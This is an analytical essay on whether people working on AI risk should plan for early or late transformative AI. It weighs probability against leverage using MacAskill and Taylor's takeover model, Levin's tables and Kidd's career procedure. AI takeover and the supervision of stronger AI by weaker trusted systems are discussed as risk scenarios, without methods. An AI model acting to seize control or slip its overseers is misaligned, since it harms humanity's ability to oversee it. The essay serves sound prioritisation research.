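Most of this dispute concerns AI takeover, in which AI systems take control of the future from humanity. MacAskill and Taylor think takeover is probably less likely if AI arrives late, because more people will have worked on preventing it and because science, philosophy and cybersecurity will have had another eight to eighteen years to advance. They also expect a slower takeoff, meaning that AI would improve more slowly once it was doing AI research itself. The fastest ways for AI to speed up its own development, such as better software, will probably come first, while slower ones, such as building more chip factories, will matter more at later dates. A slow takeoff leaves more time to use weaker, trusted AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

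They see one good argument on the other side. Today's systems learn a detailed understanding of human values from a huge amount of human writing, which may make them unusually easy to train to behave well. AI that arrives late is more likely to come from another method without that advantage.

Greenblatt goes further, claiming that most kinds of work have more leverage when the risk is higher, though he says this depends on how large one thinks the risk is. Delaney describes how a person's estimate of the risk could favor working on either early or late scenarios. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may find most of the danger concentrated in the earliest scenarios and should focus on those, while someone who thinks it very likely may regard the early scenarios as nearly hopeless and should prepare for late ones, where humanity has a better chance.

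Both conclusions follow from the S-curve rule. If the curve is equally steep in both scenarios, marginal impact is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the risk of takeover. Call the early risk e and the late risk l. The difference between the two scores is:

e(1 − e) − l(1 − l) = (e − l) × (1 − e − l)

If early AI is riskier, e − l is positive, so early work has more leverage whenever the two risks add up to less than 100%.

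| Early risk | Late risk | Early score | Late score | Higher leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 0.21 | 0.09 | Early, by a factor of 2.3 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.21 | Neither |
| 95% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.24 | Late, by a factor of about 5 |

Greenblatt's claim therefore holds for people who think the risk is moderate or low, but not for those who are very pessimistic about both scenarios, so two people can agree that early AI is more dangerous and still disagree about which scenario to work on.

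### Whether early work keeps its value

Work done to prepare for early AI may still be useful if AI arrives later. Greenblatt expects such work to transfer well in most areas, and expects work aimed at late AI to transfer less well to an early scenario. MacAskill and Taylor agree that many projects help at a range of dates. For instance, researchers who come together to deal with early AI form a community that can turn to other problems later. Delaney adds that switching from early to late scenarios is easier than the reverse, because if AI turns out to be further off, there will be time to make a new plan.

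That argument works only for projects that can wait. A movement that needs fifteen years to grow cannot start five years before the deadline and catch up by hiring more staff. The same may be true of some international agreements, where each step depends on the one before. In the Forethought note, MacAskill and Taylor give other examples of work that has more impact if AI arrives late, such as outreach to school pupils, support for junior politicians who may rise to higher office, and the growth of an AI safety community in China. Someone who puts these off until early AI has been ruled out will lose years that extra funding cannot make up for.

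Good transfer alone also does not settle the matter. Suppose early AI has a 30% chance and late AI 70%, and work aimed at either is worth 4 units if its scenario occurs. Work aimed at late AI keeps a tenth of its value if AI comes early, so its expected value is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.92. Work aimed at early AI is worth 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, plus whatever it keeps if AI comes late. To match work aimed at late AI, it must keep about 61% of its value in that case. Greenblatt can accept this requirement more easily than most people because he gives early AI a higher probability.

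Work that prepares for early AI can also do harm if AI comes late. Greenblatt thinks this is usually a small problem, but one people should still consider. Ord, for example, worries about lost credibility. A campaign that warns of disaster by 2028 may leave its supporters with less influence in 2035. People who expect AI soon may also help a careful company reach the frontier first, which may bring dangerous AI closer. Technical research on today's systems is more likely to remain useful if AI comes late than public predictions or attempts to win a race.

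### MacAskill and Taylor's model

MacAskill and Taylor's main contribution is to ask what kind of future people would get if they avoided a takeover. They compare three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In each, a planner can try to improve the future in two ways.

Takeover impact comes from making an AI takeover less likely. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Trajectory impact comes from improving the future if there is no takeover, for instance by making it harder for someone to use AI to stage a coup. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance of no takeover.

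Each is a product because the two things have to happen together. Preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules forever, and preventing the dictatorship achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway. In the newsletter edition, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a footnote gives the formula:

change in value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and K is the value of the future if people avoid one. The subscript b marks the default outcome, and x marks the outcome if the planner takes the best available action. Value runs from 0 for a future after a takeover to 1 for the best achievable future, so the expected value of the future is P × K. The formula splits the change in P × K into takeover impact and trajectory impact.

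Suppose that by default the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70% and a future without one is worth 0.20. Raising the chance to 71% adds 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, while raising the value of the future to 0.21 adds 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. In a scenario where that future is worth 0.27 by default, the same one-point cut in takeover risk adds 0.0027, or 35% more. Reducing takeover risk therefore adds more value in scenarios where the future would be good, and improving the future adds more where takeover is unlikely.

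### How good the future would be in each scenario

MacAskill and Taylor had expected later scenarios to have better futures because early AI would arrive so chaotically. A slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and more help from AI systems they could trust, and people would have had years to get used to the technology. But they came to think late AI has two disadvantages. The world would spend more years exposed to engineered pandemics and war between great powers before superhuman AI could help reduce those dangers. China would also be more likely to lead, and MacAskill and Taylor expect authoritarian control of the technology to produce a worse future.

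To put numbers on this, they assume that nearly all the value lies in reaching a "near-best" future, and that any of four failures would probably prevent it:

- Fewer than 20 people gain control of almost all the world's resources.
- Some other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic, causes extinction or does lasting damage to civilisation.
- Too few people with influence start out with good enough values.
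- People fix their values too early, adopt bad ideas or fail to reach good bargains with those who want something different.

Each author estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, assuming that there is no takeover and that people have avoided the failures listed above it. The product of the four chances is the value of the future.

| Chance of avoiding the failure | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
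|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Poor starting values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Poor reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product of the four chances | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

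Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, but the table in the note has 0.14. She and MacAskill use the lower figure to calculate that the 2035 future is 1.93 times as valuable as the 2045 one. Using 0.157, the ratio is 1.75. MacAskill's 2045 figure is also slightly off, and correcting it raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. The order of Taylor's three scenarios stays the same. MacAskill's figures for 2027 and 2045 are so close that, in effect, he only ranks 2035 above the other two.

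Taylor values the 2035 future at 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29 times the 2027 one, so a planner working to prevent takeover should favour the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there than in 2035. By MacAskill's figures, they would need to reduce it by 54% more. For example, if they could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, they would have to cut it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 one. These thresholds compare only leverage, so the planner still has to allow for how likely each scenario is.

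Nearly all of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two failures. If a planner counted only extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes, the thresholds would fall to about 4% for Taylor and 6% for MacAskill. Taylor calls her figures for values and reflection guesses that she cannot fully explain, and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about reflection. Anyone who thinks a safe and free future would achieve most of its potential, even if its people never found the best values, can largely ignore this argument for 2035.

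The low score for 2045 depends heavily on China. For the risk of extreme concentration of power, Taylor shows roughly how she reached her figures. She gives China a 10%, 30% or 50% chance of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every other country, in the early, middle and late scenarios. The US chances are 85%, 55% and 35%. If China won, she puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50%. If the US won, the risk of a coup would be 22%, 10% or 7%. For 2027 this gives:

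0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237

That leaves the 76% chance of avoiding it. The same calculation gives 80% for 2035 and 73% for 2045, close to the 75% she used.

If China's chance in 2045 were still 10%, the 2045 figure would be 93%, and the value of that future would rise to 0.19. If the last two chances also stayed at their 2035 levels, on the view that they fall mainly because of Chinese influence, the value would rise to 0.31 and 2045 would have the best future of the three. It is reasonable to expect China to gain ground, since the US has the leading companies and controls the chip supply today, which leaves it more room to lose its position than to improve it, and China may be better at expanding industrial production quickly. But the 50% chance by 2045 is a guess about geopolitics two decades away, and the ranking of late AI depends on it.

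MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that the result is fragile, and that a slightly different model, or estimates made "on a different day", could easily make the early scenario's future look best. If Taylor raised her last two probabilities for 2027 by seven or eight percentage points each, 2035 would lose its lead. They consider their main point to be the need to count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk, which holds whatever the numbers are.

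### Who should prepare for which scenario

MacAskill and Taylor think it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could beat the 29–54% threshold, and should favour planning for early AI when they work on preventing takeover. They think funders should favour planning for AI that arrives closer to 2035. If AI arrives by 2027, the shortage will be of skilled people, and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in the time left. With more time, funders could build organisations gradually. If takeoff were slow, they might also be able to pay for many AIs that do research at a human level, which would need no recruitment or training.

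The growth rates in their note support the advice to people doing direct work. If total effort on takeover multiplies by 2.1 to 6 between 2027 and 2035, then under the 1/x rule a year of work is 2.1 to 6 times as valuable in the 2027 scenario, well above either threshold. This assumes that the early scenario leaves enough time for the work to succeed at all. The comparison also covers only one more year of work, whereas MacAskill and Taylor's formula covers everything a person could do with their resources. A researcher could achieve more in nine years than in one, even if each year counted for less. When she chooses what to do next year, only the value of that year matters, unless her choice also affects how useful the later years will be.

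The end of 2027 is now little more than a year away, so fewer people can act in time than when the note appeared. The policy analyst's government job would take about two years to have an effect, so it couldn't help if AI arrived by the end of 2027, however neglected the problem is. For her, early AI has to mean AI that arrives at the end of the decade. Someone already working on safety at a leading AI company may have more influence in 2027 than in any later year.

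For people who want to improve the future if there is no takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend planning for AI that arrives in 2045. They think takeover is less likely in late scenarios, and they cannot tell whether improving the future will be easier or harder by then. People would understand the problems better and have more resources. But those now worried about AI have close ties to the leading companies, and they would probably have less influence over a government project, especially a Chinese one.

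This recommendation is weaker than it looks because the chance of avoiding takeover cannot exceed 100%. If someone puts that chance at 70% for early AI, greater safety in the late scenario can improve it by at most a factor of 1.43, and a modest loss of influence over twenty years would cancel that gain. The argument is much stronger for someone who gives humanity only a 10% chance in the early scenario, since the possible gain is then tenfold. Greenblatt considers the best objection to his own view to be about improving the future after a takeover has been avoided. If a large share of effort should go to that work, and if it has more leverage in late scenarios, then many people should prepare for late AI. He doubts both claims but says he is very uncertain.

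Later attempts to weigh these considerations have mostly favoured planning for early AI, though their evidence is not much firmer. Levin assumes that one person's work counts three times as much before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and only a third as much after 2036. He adapted those figures from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and he says they may be completely wrong. Delaney finds the reasons for planning for early AI a little stronger, and suggests planning around the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. He calls this very simplistic and suggests that people specialise, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts preparing for very early dates and school pupils for later ones. His rule also makes the decision depend mostly on the forecast. The 30% date is about 2029 for Greenblatt and about 2041 for the Forecasting Research Institute's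 experts, even leaving aside the chance they give that AGI does not arrive this century.

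## Multiplying probability by impact, and the mistakes to avoid

Once a planner has a probability and a leverage for each scenario, she multiplies the two, adds up the products and divides each product by the total. This gives the scenario's planning weight, which is its share of all the good she can expect to do:

planning weight = (probability × leverage) ÷ (sum of probability × leverage over all scenarios)

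In the policy analyst's first calculation, probability times impact was 3.0 for early AI and 2.1 for late AI. Early AI therefore gets 59% of the planning weight and late AI gets 41%, even though she thinks late AI is more than twice as likely.

### Levin's worked example

Levin published a calculation of this kind in his Multiplier essay, *Timelines to what?* (2026). He uses Greenblatt's shares of decision importance instead of probabilities. These shares reflect both when the big decisions are likely to come and how much depends on them.

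| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Product | Planning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The leverage multipliers alone move the years before 2029 from the smallest share to the largest, and the years after 2036 from the largest to the smallest. Levin adapted them from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving's 2024 survey, and they are the weakest part of the calculation. Levin admits they may be wrong and defends their size only by saying that the arguments for larger ratios seem about as good as the arguments for smaller ones.

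The sum also mixes two kinds of quantity. Levin says the factor of 3 applies to "pre-2029 worlds", presumably those where transformative AI arrives before 2029. But Greenblatt's shares are for calendar periods, and every period contains decisions from several kinds of world. People will make some important decisions in 2028 even if AI doesn't arrive until 2040, and they may still be making important decisions more than a decade after it arrives.

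The table below illustrates how much this matters, using an invented split of Greenblatt's 100 points between worlds. Each row still adds up to his share for the period, with the two middle periods combined. The last two columns multiply each world's points by Levin's figure for that world and rescale the results.

| Decisions made | AI before 2029 (× 3) | AI in 2029–2036 (× 1) | AI after 2036 (× 1/3) | Product | Planning weight |
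|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 31.7 | 24% |
| 2029–2036 | 10 | 29 | 6 | 61.0 | 47% |
| After 2036 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 37.3 | 29% |

The weight on the years before 2029 falls from 44% to 24%. (Starting work at once would still beat the master's degree in Levin's example, though by much less.)

The multipliers could also describe when people do the work. Effort before 2029 may count for more, whenever AI arrives, because few others are working on the problem yet. On that reading Levin's sum is correct, but the planner must estimate how leverage changes with the date of the work rather than the date of AI's arrival.

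### Weighting by impact or conditioning on it

Weighting by impact keeps every scenario in the calculation, including those where a planner can do only a little. She may be tempted to condition on impact instead, which means treating the scenario where her effort matters most as certain and forgetting the rest.

Suppose the analyst rates her country's appetite for AI regulation from 0 to 10. She thinks low values more likely, so her probability falls in a straight line from its highest point at 0 to nothing at 10. With very little appetite, no useful law will pass whatever she does. With a great deal, good laws will pass without her. She therefore models the chance of adequate regulation, p, as an S-curve centred on 5:

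p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5 × (x − 5)))

Here x is the appetite for regulation. Her leverage is proportional to the slope of this curve, p(1 − p), and the planning weight at each x is proportional to (10 − x) × p(1 − p).

| Appetite for regulation | Probability | Share of possible impact |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 64% | 24% |
| 4 to 6 | 20% | 64% |
| Above 6 | 16% | 12% |

If she conditions on impact, she prepares for the range from 4 to 6, where nearly two-thirds of her possible impact lies. That range has only a 20% chance, so she will probably end up outside it, and she will have ignored the other 36% of her possible impact. She will also treat a 3 and a 7 as equally worth preparing for, because the curve is equally steep at both. Weighting by probability gives the 3 about 2.3 times as much weight, because it is that much more likely. It also lowers the most valuable point to prepare for from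 5 to about 4.8. That shift hardly matters here, but it would be larger if she were surer that appetite would be low.

Keeping probability and leverage in separate columns also makes the plan easier to revise. Suppose someone finds a way to get useful rules past a reluctant parliament, which raises her leverage below 4 to half her leverage in the middle range. The low range then deserves more weight than the middle one (0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32, against 0.20 × 1). An analyst who had stopped thinking about the low range might miss the change.

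Conditioning on one scenario also hides the harm a plan does in the others. Suppose a campaign for an emergency law would achieve 10 units of good in the middle range, but its supporters would lose 3 units of credibility in every other scenario. If the middle range has a 20% probability, the campaign's expected value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, but someone who assumes the middle range would count only the gain of 10.

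### Playing to your outs

Card players have a rule called "playing to your outs", which resembles conditioning on impact and is sometimes exactly right. Wizards of the Coast's *Playing Ahead, Playing Behind* (2015) explains it for *Magic: The Gathering*, a card game in which two players try to reduce each other's life total to zero. An out is a card or event that a losing player needs to win, and the rule is to play as if it will come.

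In the article's example, the player can win only if she draws End Hostilities, a card that removes the creatures from the board. She can play normally, or she can prepare for the card by keeping a creature in her hand and sacrificing another to protect her life total. If she doesn't draw the card, she loses either way. If she does, she will probably win if she has prepared and probably lose if she hasn't. She therefore has nothing to lose by assuming she will draw it, even if her deck contains only one copy.

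This works only because every other path loses. Suppose the card has a 10% chance of coming, and when it comes she wins 70% of the time if she has prepared and 20% if she hasn't. Preparing wins only when the card comes, so it wins 7% of games overall. Normal play wins 2%, plus whatever it wins in the 90% of games where the card doesn't come. If it wins more than about 5.6% of those, she should play normally. The article's advice for a player with several outs is to ask how likely each one is and how to play for all of them at once, which amounts to weighting them.

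The best-known case is a professional match between Craig Jones and Olivier Ruel. Jones was losing, and his last card could deal 4 damage to an attacking creature or to Ruel, who had 7 life left. He aimed it at Ruel, then drew a card that dealt the remaining 3. Luck decided the match, but a 2016 article from Wizards of the Coast argues that Jones had also picked the likelier route. Several cards in his deck could deal 3 damage, while the cautious play of targeting the creature would have worked only if Ruel added nothing strong and Jones drew well for several turns. The article also advises players to give up on some opponents. Four reserve cards might raise the chance of beating a very unfavourable type of deck to 30%, but they could do more good in matches that are already close.

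Jeffrey Ladish brought the phrase into the debate about AI in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who thought humanity very likely doomed and urged people to "die with dignity" by improving its odds of survival. Ladish thought the two slogans described the same strategy, but he found Yudkowsky's depressing and expected his own to motivate him to work harder. He also warned readers not to bet everything on one clever scheme, and wrote that someone with no outs should spend most of their time looking for them.

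Several readers replied that the analogy fails here, because a Magic player knows what is in her deck and nobody knows all the ways AI could go well. A plan that makes sense if there is no other hope may do damage if there is one. One reader noted that a possible out is for the next few turns to go less badly than expected, in which case sound ordinary play beats almost any gamble. Another expected that a hundred people playing to a hundred different outs would get in each other's way. Ladish conceded that he did not then know of any outs, though he thought that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people would have to find them.

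The readers' objection is even stronger when the choice is between early and late AI. Few planners think one of those scenarios is hopeless and the other is humanity's only chance. As long as effort can help in both, a planner who assumes one of them gives up some of the good they could do in the other, and they have to multiply probability by impact to find out how much.

### Assumptions that pile up

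Yudkowsky had attacked the habit of assuming good luck years earlier in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue between two invented characters. Amber has invested in a company that builds trading drones, and Coral, a computer security expert, tells her that its carelessness makes a secure product almost impossible. Amber suggests assuming that Coral is wrong, since the company can only succeed if she is. Coral replies that a person might get away with one such unlikely assumption in a lifetime, but that making a practice of it is "sheer madness".

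The danger is that the assumptions multiply. Suppose the analyst assumes that AI will arrive in the early 2030s, that a sympathetic government will be in office and that a particular safety technique will work. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

Suppose a plan rests on three independent assumptions, each 30% likely. Each may feel like a modest bet, but the chance that all three are true is less than one in thirty-five. Even five independent assumptions at 70% each have only about a 17% chance of all being true. If the assumptions tend to be true together, the joint probability is higher, but for the three at 30% it cannot exceed 30%.

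Preparing for a 2.7% scenario can still be right, but only if leverage there is more than 36 times as high as in the remaining 97.3% (0.973 ÷ 0.027). A planner who keeps a running product of her assumptions' probabilities can judge whether she believes that. Amber keeps no such record and makes the assumption whenever her chances start to look poor, so her plans become less realistic as the news gets worse. The dialogue contains no evidence about how often real people do this. "Once in a lifetime" is a rule of thumb, and a planner who writes down the running product needs it less.

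Ladish usefully distinguishes convenient assumptions from things that have to go right. If humanity can survive only if a technique works, companies adopt it and governments enforce it, a researcher may reasonably work on the technique while doubting that the other two steps will happen. If each step has a 30% chance of success, raising the first to 40% adds 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.9 percentage points, to the overall chance. The researcher can ignore the other two steps when comparing ways to improve the technique, as long as those improvements don't differ in how they affect the other steps. She has to include them when comparing her project with one that doesn't depend on them.

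### Planning only for worlds where alignment succeeds

Some people who worry about AI plan around its median arrival date among the futures where humanity survives. They reason that nothing they do matters in the doomed futures. If humanity survives, people have probably gained extra time, perhaps through an international agreement, so this date is usually later than the forecast date.

It gives too much weight to scenarios where success was likely anyway. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late, and the chance of aligning it is 25% if it arrives early and 95% if it arrives late.

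| Method | Weight on early AI | Weight on late AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plan only for success: probability × p | 10% | 90% |
| Plan only for failure: probability × (1 − p) | 87% | 13% |
| Weight by the slope of an S-curve: probability × p(1 − p) | 63% | 37% |

Planning for success puts 90% of the weight on a scenario with little left to fix. The opposite rule, planning for the worlds that go wrong, is no better or worse justified. If effort moves the odds equally far in both scenarios, the slope gives the right ranking, which here is the reverse of the one from planning for success.

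The shortcut of planning for success does little harm if success is unlikely whether AI arrives early or late. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so multiplying by it hardly changes the result. If the chance of success is 1% with early AI and 5% with late AI, planning for success and weighting by the slope both give about 8% of the weight to early AI and 92% to late AI.

The extra time is a problem for both pessimists and optimists. If most surviving futures are ones where somebody delayed dangerous AI by five years, then a planner who adopts their later date is relying on other people to secure the delay. Securing it may be the most valuable work available, and it has to happen before the earlier date. There is also no single narrowly successful future that everyone can prepare for. The world where a diplomat makes the most difference, because a treaty would otherwise just fail, may be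 quite different from the one where a researcher does, because a technique would otherwise just fall short.

### Counting neglectedness twice

Effective altruists often compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. In the formal version, tractability is the share of a problem that each 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more unit of effort increases those resources. Multiplying the two gives the share of the problem that one more unit would solve.

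An analyst who estimates leverage directly and then multiplies it by neglectedness counts neglectedness twice. Suppose the early problem will receive 100 researcher-years of work and the late one 1,000. Under Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule, an extra year achieves ten times as much on the early problem. If the analyst includes that factor of ten in her leverage estimate and then multiplies by another ten because early AI is neglected, she favours early work by a factor of 100 instead of 10.

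Levin criticized the wider use of neglectedness in *tlevin's Quick takes* in March 2025. He called it "just a heuristic for tractability" and said people should look directly at what more resources would achieve. Much of the money in a crowded field may be badly spent, so newcomers can still find good opportunities there, as he thinks some have in US political campaigning.

Karthik Tadepalli replied that if many think tanks were already planning polls on AI safety and many funders were eager to pay for them, one more funder would achieve nothing, however important and feasible the polls were. Benjamin Tereick similarly said that a planner needs to know whether someone else will solve the problem if she doesn't. Levin accepted that this was relevant. David Moss suggested that neglectedness is a useful separate factor for comparing broad fields, but that an estimate for one specific project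 can already allow for what others are doing.

Moss's distinction is useful for planning across scenarios. A proper estimate of leverage already accounts for what other people will do, so the planner should not adjust for neglectedness again.

It is also easy to count a scenario's danger twice. Greenblatt gives higher risk as one reason early AI offers more leverage. Someone who has already given the early years a larger share of decision importance for that reason should leave it out of the multiplier. Borrowed figures need the same check, because Levin's 44% already includes a forecast, while MacAskill and Taylor's thresholds in the Forethought note do not.

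### Mistaking a planning weight for a forecast

Planning weights are easy to mistake for probabilities because they are percentages that sum to 100. Levin gives the years before 2029 a planning weight of 44%, which is not his probability that transformative AI arrives by then. The weight is well above the 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 that he takes from Greenblatt.

If a colleague mistakes the 44% for a forecast and applies the leverage multipliers again, the products become 135, 25, 20 and 4.4, and the weight on the years before 2029 rises to 73%. A third person could do the same with her figure and raise it further. None of them would have learned anything new about AI, but a planner who hears such numbers often enough may start to believe them.

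Two people with the same forecast can also have different planning weights, because their skills and goals differ. If the analyst has to brief a minister on when AI may arrive, she should give her probabilities, not her planning weights. She should also use her probabilities to plan her pension or decide whether to have children, because those choices depend on what is likely to happen to her and little on her power to change the outcome.

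### Goals other than winning

Wizards of the Coast tells Magic players never to concede, except to save time or to hide information they may need in a later game. Both exceptions serve goals outside the current game. A player who thinks only about the cards that could still win her the game will never resign. Suppose instead that she weighs a win, which she values at 200 points, against an hour's rest before the next round, which she values at 4. She should play on while her chance of winning is above 2% and resign when it falls below that.

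Planning weights can't show where that threshold lies, because rescaling the products to add up to 100% removes the size of their total. The analyst's products of 3.0 and 2.1 gave weights of 59% and 41%, and products of 0.003 and 0.0021 would give the same weights. She can use the weights to see how her possible impact divides between early and late AI, but not to judge whether the work is worth doing at all.

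To decide whether to take the government job, she needs the figures from before the rescaling, in units she can compare with everything else she cares about. Suppose the job would mean moving away from her family, and she would give up 2 units of impact a year to avoid that. At 3.0 units a year, the job is worth taking. If she had overestimated her leverage tenfold in both scenarios, the job would be worth only 0.3 units a year and she should stay near her family, even though her planning weights would still be 59% and 41%.

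## Choosing a plan for one person

The policy analyst can't choose when AI arrives, so she will be following her plan in whichever scenario turns out to be real. The plan's expected value therefore has to include what it would achieve in every scenario. She can't choose a plan from the planning weights alone, because a plan made for one scenario usually does some good in others.

Suppose she now has three options. She could take the government job and start direct work at once, train for two years and then look for a more senior post, or spend ten years building a new research field. The scores in this table are imaginary, and each covers everything the plan would achieve in that scenario.

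| Plan | Early AI (25%) | Middle (35%) | Late (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work now | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Training first | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5.1 |
| Building a field | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4.7 |

For training, the sum is 0.25 × 1 + 0.35 × 7 + 0.40 × 6 = 5.1, which makes it the best of the three. It is the top plan only if AI arrives in the middle period, and that isn't even the likeliest scenario, but it is also a good second choice if AI arrives late. Building a field has the highest score in the table, in the likeliest scenario, and still loses because it achieves so little at the other dates. (A planner who cared most about the worst case would choose direct work instead.)

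### Kidd's procedure

Ryan Kidd proposed a quicker method for people who want to become AI safety researchers. He had noticed that many newcomers come to believe AI will arrive soon and probably end in disaster, then drop everything for projects that could pay off in time, though they lack the skills to contribute much so quickly. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, he asks them to do four things:

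1. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042.
2. Write the plan they would follow if they were certain of each date.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date, and work towards the plan with the highest product.

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.) The analyst's best plans for the three dates are direct work, training and field-building, so she gets:

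- Direct work: 0.25 × 8 = 2.0
- Training: 0.35 × 7 = 2.45
- Building a field: 0.40 × 10 = 4.0

If she used Kidd's method, she would choose to build a field, which is worth 0.4 units less than training. The method goes wrong because it ignores transfer, the value a plan keeps when AI arrives at a date the plan wasn't made for. Training gets 2.65 of its 5.1 units from transfer, while field-building gets only 0.7 of its 4.7. If Greenblatt is right that work aimed at early AI transfers better than work aimed at late AI, the method will tend to favour late plans too much.

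It also considers only plans that are the best for some date. A fourth plan that scored 5 in every scenario would be left off the analyst's list, because a specialised plan would beat it for each date. Yet its expected value of 5.0 would be higher than that of direct work or field-building.

Kidd partly allows for this. The "~" in his title stands for "roughly", and he suggests blending the plans, particularly for people who prefer to be sure of having some impact. A newcomer might choose a research project that could help soon and also teach skills for later. Kidd wrote the post in half an hour after a few hours' thought, and the flaw is easy to fix by scoring every plan at every date, which takes nine estimates instead of three.

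Some of Kidd's other advice also applies to the repaired version. He warns people not to adjust their probabilities to justify a plan they already prefer. He also reminds them that their impact may depend on how AI develops. For instance, someone who studies the inner workings of AI systems may achieve less if AI arrives before those methods can be scaled up to large models. Planners can choose their own dates. One reader who expected AI within five years wanted to use 2024, 2026 and 2028, and Kidd had no objection. A newcomer in late 2026 should certainly move the first date, since almost no training could produce results by 2027.

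### How useful beginners are

Several readers thought Kidd underrated what beginners can do. One pointed out that a few people had made useful contributions in their first year, though most of them already had a background in machine learning. The same reader added that several respected senior researchers had only a few years' experience. Another said that people who choose a doctorate because they expect to have no impact if AI arrives early often consider only research and overlook governance and public outreach.

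*Policy career planning in the age of imminent* makes a similar claim about policy, reporting from personal observation that many people have gone from knowing very little to being a top expert in some niche within 12 months. This is possible because many policy problems are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and some are so narrow that one person can read nearly everything about them in a few months. But these are success stories, and without knowing how many people tried and failed, the analyst can't tell how likely she is to succeed.

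If she could, her best plan might change. Raising the score for direct work in the early scenario from 8 to 12 would bring the expected value of direct work to 5.2, just ahead of training. A beginner who gives it a low score because she assumes beginners can't contribute may therefore pick the wrong plan.

### Plans that teach the planner something

In another reply to Kidd, a reader argued that the plan a person follows affects how good their next estimates will be. Someone who plans as if they were certain of a date sees no value in learning more about timelines, or about how useful they would be at other dates. Kidd tells people to revisit their plans often, but the reader noted that this doesn't help much if the plan produces little new evidence.

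The value of such evidence can be calculated. Suppose the analyst thinks she is equally likely to be good or bad at the work that training leads to. Training is worth 8 units if she is good at it and 2.2 if she is bad, which averages to the same 5.1 as before. If a short internship could tell her which, she would train only if she was good at it and otherwise build a field:

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4.7 = 6.35

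The internship is therefore worth taking if she gives up less than 1.25 units of impact to do it. A real internship would give a less certain answer and so be worth less, but the result still strongly supports another reader's advice to try research before starting a doctorate.

A plan can also include a change of direction. One reader suggested choosing a strategy for the next few years together with what to do if AI hasn't arrived by then. The analyst might do direct work first and train later if the early scenario doesn't happen. If that plan scores 8, 3 and 6, its expected value is 5.45, higher than any plan in the table. She can't leave field-building until later in the same way if the field needs all ten years to grow.

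Deciding how long to keep exploring is harder. One reader borrowed a rule from a puzzle in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and can't hire anyone already rejected. To maximize the chance of hiring the best candidate, the employer should reject roughly the first 37% (1/e) and then hire the next one who is better than all of those. With 15 years until dangerous AI, this would mean exploring for five or six years. But the reader couldn't decide when his exploring had begun. If he counted his years as a software engineer, he had about three years of exploring left, and if he also counted his computer science degree, he had less than one. The puzzle is also a poor model of a career, since people can often return to an earlier option and a second-best job is still worth having.

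### How long training takes to pay back

The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours suggests that people consider whether to choose work that produces results sooner, given their situation and what suits them. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd argues in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* that this still leaves time to learn new skills. If a year of training makes someone 20% more productive, he says, they will make up for that year in about four or five years.

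To check this, let T be the number of years in which a person can have an impact, d the years they spend training and g the gain in effectiveness. Without training they achieve T units, and with it they achieve (1 + g) × (T − d). Training pays if the second number is larger, which means:

g > d ÷ (T − d)

If a one-year course makes someone 20% more effective, they need five years of work afterwards to make up for the year spent training, or six years including the course. Someone with only five years in total would need a gain of more than 25%. Todd's claim that training is worthwhile even over five years is therefore slightly too optimistic for a 20% gain, though he adds that many people can gain more than that by retraining in machine learning or moving into policy.

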